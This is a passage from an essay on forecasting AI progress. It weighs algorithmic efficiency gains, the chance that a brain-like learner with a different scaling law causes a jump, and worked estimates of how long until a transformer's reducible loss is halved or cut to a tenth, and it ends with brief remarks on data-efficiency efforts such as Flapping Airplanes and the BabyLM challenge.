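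The annual rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The team imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. Zero may be too low, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs also rises with compute. Even so, a steep historical trend can come from applying one good idea at larger and larger scales, without any new ideas.

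#### How much of the progress is algorithmic?

Some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that combined model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The split could differ for large models, which are less sensitive to poor text.

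The gains from cleaner text and from better model design might not transfer equally to a new algorithm. A brain-like learner that reads text could benefit from cleaner text, but many of the design improvements suit only transformers, so developers would have to find equivalents for them.

Estimates of the overall rate in the studies that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. The author's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The threefold rate in the review of Cotra's forecast is therefore reasonable but not settled.

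### The case for a jump

If a new method has a better scaling exponent, its advantage when discovered depends on how large training runs are by then. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that would bring a 3-fold gain today but a 100-fold gain if discovered later, when training runs were larger. Similarly, if nobody had thought of the transformer until training runs reached 10²² FLOP, its improvement over the LSTM would have looked like a sudden leap.

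Alexander's account of ChatGPT's development supports this case more than his own. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. The hardware now exists, so a laboratory could quickly find enough compute to train a brain-sized model with a paradigm invented in 2030. An improvement that once took five years might then take one training run, which is hard to reconcile with progress continuing at the same rate.

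We may have already passed the crossing point for a brain-like algorithm. If the algorithm needed no more compute than the lifetime anchor, today's computers would be large enough, and researchers who discovered it would not need to wait for budgets to grow.

However, larger computers also make a better method easier to notice. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would now obviously beat an LSTM. A thousandfold advantage shouldn't stay hidden for long if researchers are trying anything close to the right method. This argument is stronger for improvements that researchers can reach through a series of small changes than for an algorithm that works only once many parts are in place, or one that loses to transformers in the small tests researchers use to screen ideas.

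Past algorithmic progress only weakly supports the case for a jump. Ho and colleagues compared the pace of progress before and after various dates. It looked much faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but only slightly faster after most other dates. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though their data were too noisy to rule out a smaller one. Training runs in 2017 were tiny by current standards, so there was less room for a jump than there would be now.

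### The forecast under each possible answer

A worked example shows how much depends on which scaling law a new algorithm follows. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when reducible loss will fall to half of today's best value, and when it will fall to a tenth. The assumptions are:

- A transformer's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), as the Epoch AI constants imply under the best split.
- The compute in the largest training runs grows 3.6 times a year, the recent rate that Astral Codex Ten reports, and nothing else improves.
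- The new learner is available today, has the same irreducible loss, and performs as its curve predicts from the first run.

With transformers alone, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.18), or 47, times as much compute. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, that takes 3.0 years. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 360,000 times as much compute, or 10.0 years. All the properties of the new learners in the table are also assumptions.

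| Answer | Assumed new learner | Years to half | Years to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same law | Identical curve | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Same exponent, better coefficient | Needs a tenth of the compute at every loss | 1.2 | 8.2 |
| Different exponent | 0.25, crossing at 1,000 times today's largest budget | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Different exponent | 0.25, crossing at today's largest budget | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Different exponent | 0.25, crossing at a millionth of today's largest budget | 0 | 4.2 |
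| Different form | Equal today, then halves its loss with each extra budget of today's size | 0.5 | 1.1 |

If a new learning algorithm follows the same scaling law, forecasts extrapolated from current trends still hold, even if its mechanism is very different. For example, a brain-inspired rule that computed the same gradient as backpropagation with the same amount of compute would follow the same law.

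A tenfold efficiency gain from a better coefficient brings every date forward by 1.8 years, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. An industry-wide forecast might not need correcting if it already assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, because a tenfold gain is then only about two years of normal progress. Progress would outpace the forecast only if the new algorithm's gain came on top of the improvements forecasters already expect. A thousandfold gain would be much harder to fit within expected progress, since it would bring every date forward by 5.4 years and put the first target within reach immediately.

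If the new learner has a different exponent, the error grows with the length of the forecast. When the curves cross at today's largest budget, there is no jump, and the new learner reaches the nearer target 0.8 years sooner and the farther one 2.8 years sooner. If they crossed at a budget 1,000 times larger, developers would have no reason to switch for 5.4 years, and the nearer date wouldn't change. If they crossed at a millionth of today's budget, the first full-size run would cut reducible loss to 38% of the transformer's. The exponent alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so forecasters also need to know where the curves cross.

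A scaling curve with a different form could produce almost any result. In the example, the wait falls from ten years to just over one because each additional budget of today's size halves the remaining reducible loss. But a curve of another form might fall quickly at first and then level off above the target. Developers would then go back to transformers, and the original forecast would be right. It would be easy to mistake one curve for the other in small experiments.

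These dates are for loss, and halving the reducible loss doesn't correspond to a fixed change in what a model can do. The dates are probably also too early, because the first version of a new algorithm would need debugging and tuning. A brain-like learner's main advantage might also be that it needs fewer examples, and if it does more computation on each one, its total compute may not fall.

### Current bets on data efficiency

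Progress in language models could stall for lack of good text, and a learner as data-efficient as a child would be most valuable then. Dwarkesh Podcast raises this possibility because developers can filter a fixed stock of web pages only so far. It leaves open whether text written by models can make up for the shortage, and gives no particular reason to expect a stall.

The research lab Flapping Airplanes aims to build "models inspired by the data efficiency of biology", according to Sequoia's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, an announcement from one of the lab's investors. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* reports that the founders take inspiration from the brain but don't want to be bound by it. According to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*, the lab raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, but has kept its specific research directions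 secret. Investors are therefore funding the idea that brains have a better scaling law, or at least a better coefficient, but the lab has released no scaling curve to compare with a transformer's.

BabyLM is a public challenge to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. By 2025 its entrants had found that recombining a small dataset in new ways can partly make up for its size, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. They had struggled to train a data-efficient model on images and language together, which is closer to how children learn. Entrants could make their results much more useful to forecasters by training the same method on many different amounts of text and comparing it with a well-tuned transformer at each amount.
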